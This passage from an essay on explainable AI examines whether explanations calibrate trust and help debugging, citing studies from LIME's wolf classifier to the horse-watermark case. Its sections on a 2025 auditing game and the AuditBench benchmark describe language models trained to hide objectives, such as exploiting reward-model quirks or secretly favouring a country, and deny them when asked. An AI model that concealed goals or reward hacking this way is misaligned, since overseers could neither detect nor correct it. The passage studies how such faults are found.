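Other experiments had similar results. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people read answers from a language model. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that another group found explanations increased trust in correct and incorrect suggestions alike, while clickable sources had a more balanced effect. A source gives people something to check, which fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help only when they make checking easier.

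These results count against adding explanations to improve reliance, but they provide little evidence about whether correctness matters. The researchers compared people with and without explanations, or with longer and shorter ones, and did not compare correct explanations with incorrect ones. A faithful account of why a model reached a wrong answer can also persuade people to accept that answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also cites evidence that explanations help people decide when to delegate a task to an AI if the explanations show how the AI's reasoning differs from their own.

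### Whether correct explanations lower trust in bad models

If trust needs correct explanations, a correct explanation should lower people's trust in a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this when they introduced LIME in 2016. They trained a classifier on pictures in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not, so it learned to recognise wolves by the snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 people who had studied machine learning. Ten people trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a clue the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25. The study had no control group, so some participants may have become more suspicious simply because the researchers asked them twice.

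Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, found that true information can have the opposite effect. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time, so the model's accuracy of 93.7 per cent is less impressive than it sounds.

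Eighty-three people, divided into three groups, each judged whether eight candidates would pass an exam. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and a note about who had built the model. The second group also saw accuracy figures. The third group saw all of this, plus the real exam results of similar candidates and charts comparing each candidate with others.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the others. Following the model accounted for 89 per cent of their mistakes, compared with 75 per cent for the others. They also trusted the model more than people who saw the least information did (25.3 against 16.8 on the trust scale). People who saw the least gave the model the lowest ratings for how fairly it treated different races. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

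No group saw a correct explanation, such as "The model predicts that every Black man will fail", so this result doesn't refute the view that explanations need to be correct. It does show that an explanation can mislead people even when every statement in it is true. Charts of a candidate's grades can lead people to assume that the model uses grades, which this model didn't.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of the prediction in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* They used a loan model that favoured men and surveyed 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each person saw seven applicants, with the model's recommendation for each and a chart explaining it. Two applicants were identical except for sex, and the model recommended a loan for only one.

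Among the 438 people who saw charts from existing tools such as SHAP and LIME, those who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a modest correlation of −0.28. The reason seems to be that they perceived more bias in it. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 points more perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 points less trust. The indirect effect of each extra point of comprehension was therefore about 0.63 points less trust. When Kaufman and colleagues controlled for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect of its own.

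They also ran follow-up experiments that come close to the test for warranted trust. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Redesigning the chart so that people noticed less bias in an equally unfair model also raised trust, by 0.19 standard deviations, although people understood the model about as well with either chart. Their trust was therefore only partly warranted, since it also depended on the chart's design.

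Together, these experiments support the prediction when an explanation reveals something that people recognise as a fault. Sex discrimination and reliance on snow are easy to recognise as faults. A correct explanation could also lower trust in a good model. The bank that used sex to correct its biased records treated men and women equally, but an applicant who learned only that its model used sex would probably distrust the model.

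### The horse and the watermark

The best-known case of debugging with explanations comes from 2019, when Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that did well on a standard collection of photographs. They used a method that passes the classifier's output backwards through its calculations and divides it among the pixels. On some of the horse pictures, the resulting heatmap highlighted a line of text in the corner instead of the horse. The text was a photographer's watermark naming the source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had it, and the classifier had learned to treat it as a sign of a horse. Accuracy figures hadn't revealed the problem because the test pictures came from the same collection, so the text appeared there too.

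The heatmap gave the researchers a hypothesis, and they confirmed it by editing pictures. When they removed the text from a picture of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the text onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

These tests would have been just as convincing if the idea had come from a lucky guess. Clark and colleagues later found that similar heatmaps highlight watermarks even for networks trained without any. If Lapuschkin and colleagues had been studying such a network, removing the text would probably have made little difference. They would have wasted some time but not reached a false conclusion.

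The heatmaps were still useful because nobody had thought to test the text before. A person also had to notice that the highlighted pixels were text and that text has nothing to do with horses.

### Faults that nobody suspects

In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations would reveal this kind of fault to someone who didn't know to look for it. They added artificial cues to medical X-rays and photographs of dogs, including a text tag, a stripe and a blurred background, and trained models that were shown to rely on them. The explanations they tried were feature attributions, methods that measure how much a model uses a concept the researcher chooses, and methods that find the most influential training examples. None of these methods worked when the user didn't know about the cue in advance, and they did especially badly on cues that are hard to see, such as the blur.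 Feature attributions also gave false alarms, suggesting that models relied on a cue when they didn't.

The blur was understandably hard to find. A researcher can measure how much a model uses the concept of blur only if she has already thought of blur, and a heatmap can show her that the background matters but not what about it matters. The watermark was an easier case because it occupied a small area and looked out of place once someone noticed it.

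In a 2020 experiment, Adebayo and colleagues showed people attributions for models with deliberate defects. People failed to identify the defective models from the attributions and relied mainly on whether the models' predictions were right. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study had similar difficulty with the spike at age 38 even though their charts were correct, so correct explanations are not enough for debugging either.

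### Searching for a hidden objective

Debugging a language model can be harder because the fault may be a general tendency rather than reliance on a visible cue. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere designed a game around finding such a fault. They trained a language model with the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They gave the model documents describing quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these quirks but would not disclose this when asked.

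Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to the model's internals and training data, and they discovered the objective using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches through the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it did not find the objective.

Sparse autoencoders provided useful clues, but the three successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents about the quirks. Some people cite the game as a success for interpretability, though we can't tell from it how much the autoencoders contributed. As with the watermark, the teams didn't have to rely on the clues alone, because they could look up the documents and test the model's behaviour.

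In the same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders. The team wanted to detect harmful requests, including kinds missing from the training examples. A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted directly to a model's activations, did this very well. Classifiers that used the autoencoders' features did worse, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team decided to make sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. But it reported that autoencoders could still help find spurious patterns in poor datasets, so they may suggest useful hypotheses even if they are poor detectors.

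Lee and colleagues give several reasons why such features are unreliable for repairing a model. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change can have different effects on similar inputs. Different features can also appear to control the same behaviour. They cite a refusal feature that researchers had found using text in chat format, but which didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

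They contrast this with concept bottleneck models, in which a network first predicts concepts that experts have specified and then bases its output on them. When medical experts corrected the predicted concepts in a model of knee X-rays, its performance improved significantly. Correcting a concept can change the diagnosis because the model bases its diagnosis on the concepts. However, experts have to specify the concepts, which often don't transfer to other tasks.

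At the end of 2025, Neel Nanda and other members of the DeepMind team argued that researchers should judge interpretability by measurable progress on such practical tasks. Barez and colleagues list this "pragmatic" approach as one of six current orientations, alongside an "ambitious" one whose goal is to understand models completely. Pragmatic researchers apply the fifth view to developers, since they judge an explanation by what developers can do with it.

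*AuditBench*, a benchmark from 2026, makes this kind of judgement easier. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring a particular country, that it doesn't reveal when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools that gave access to a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and read the answers. Some tools did well when researchers tested them on their own but did not improve the agent's investigations. A tool can produce good evidence that an investigator overlooks or misinterprets, as the data scientists did with the spike at 38.

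These results come from an AI agent, and people might use the tools better or worse. The researchers also planted the faults, which may be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

### Discovery and certification

Much of the disagreement about debugging comes from confusing the use of an explanation to discover a fault with its use to certify that a model has none. A rough explanation can be very useful for discovery if the developer has another way to test for the fault.

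Suppose a model has 100 features and misuses five of them. The developer can test any feature directly, but each test takes an hour. The table compares two explanation methods. One flags 80 per cent of the misused features and 20 per cent of the others. The other flags 20 per cent of each group.

| | Features flagged | Faults among them | Faults among the features not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough but informative method | 23 | 4 | 1 of 77 (1.3%) |
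| Uninformative method | 20 | 1 | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The informative method is wrong about 19 of the 23 features it flags, so anyone who treated its output as a list of faults would be badly misled. But a developer who tests all 23 features will find four of the five faults in 23 hours instead of 100. With the uninformative method, she would do no better than by testing 20 features at random.

Neither method allows her to certify the model, because she would still leave at least one fault in it. The informative method reduces the chance that an unflagged feature is faulty from 5 per cent to 1.3 per cent. The uninformative method leaves it at 5 per cent, so its failure to flag a feature is no evidence that the feature is safe. Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that, for cues nobody suspects, many explanation methods are closer to the uninformative one.

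A developer needs a more correct explanation to fix a fault than to find it. If she learns only that the background affects the model's output, she knows where to investigate, but she can't fix the model until she knows that it uses the background's blur.

Schuster and Boge say that researchers debugging a model need more faithful explanations than users deciding whether to trust a prediction. This is plausible for repair and certification but not for discovery. It also doesn't follow that users can do without correct explanations, because they usually can't test what they are told.

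To establish trust in a model, they recommend checking whether different explanation methods agree, provided that each method also gives consistent results in relevantly similar cases. But they acknowledge that all the methods may be wrong in the same way.

Defenders of correctness have two good replies to the case for rough explanations. The first is that false leads waste time. An hour per test is optimistic for a large language model, because a suspected fault may be hard to state precisely and the only way to test it may be to retrain the model. The second is that false leads can distract people from what they would have noticed without help. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted a classifier's decisions less accurately when shown saliency maps that contained no information about it than when shown no explanation.

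The more serious reply is that people treat a failure to find a fault as proof that there isn't one. A developer who has looked at a hundred sensible heatmaps will feel reassured, and a manager who wants to launch the product has an incentive to agree with her. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

This second problem arises from how people use explanations, so better procedures could reduce it. A company could refuse to count a clean result as evidence of safety unless the same people, using the same method, had found planted faults of a similar kind. This rule would immediately expose the uninformative method in the table. It would be less effective against a fault unlike any the company had thought to plant.

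An experiment could help decide between the two sides. Developers would examine models with planted faults, including kinds they had not been warned about, and models without any. They would all have the same amount of time and would receive correct explanations, rough explanations or none.

If developers with rough explanations confirmed as many faults as those with correct ones, and cleared no more faulty models, this would be strong evidence that debugging doesn't need correct explanations. If developers with rough explanations found fewer faults than those with no explanations, or cleared more faulty models, those who think debugging needs correct explanations would have the better case.

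A similar experiment could settle the question about trust. The defenders predict that correct explanations will widen the gap between people's trust in sound models and their trust in faulty ones, and that incorrect explanations won't. If incorrect explanations widened the gap just as much, that would count against the defenders' view. If simply reporting each model's test results widened it as much as a correct explanation did, people would not need an explanation to decide which model to trust.
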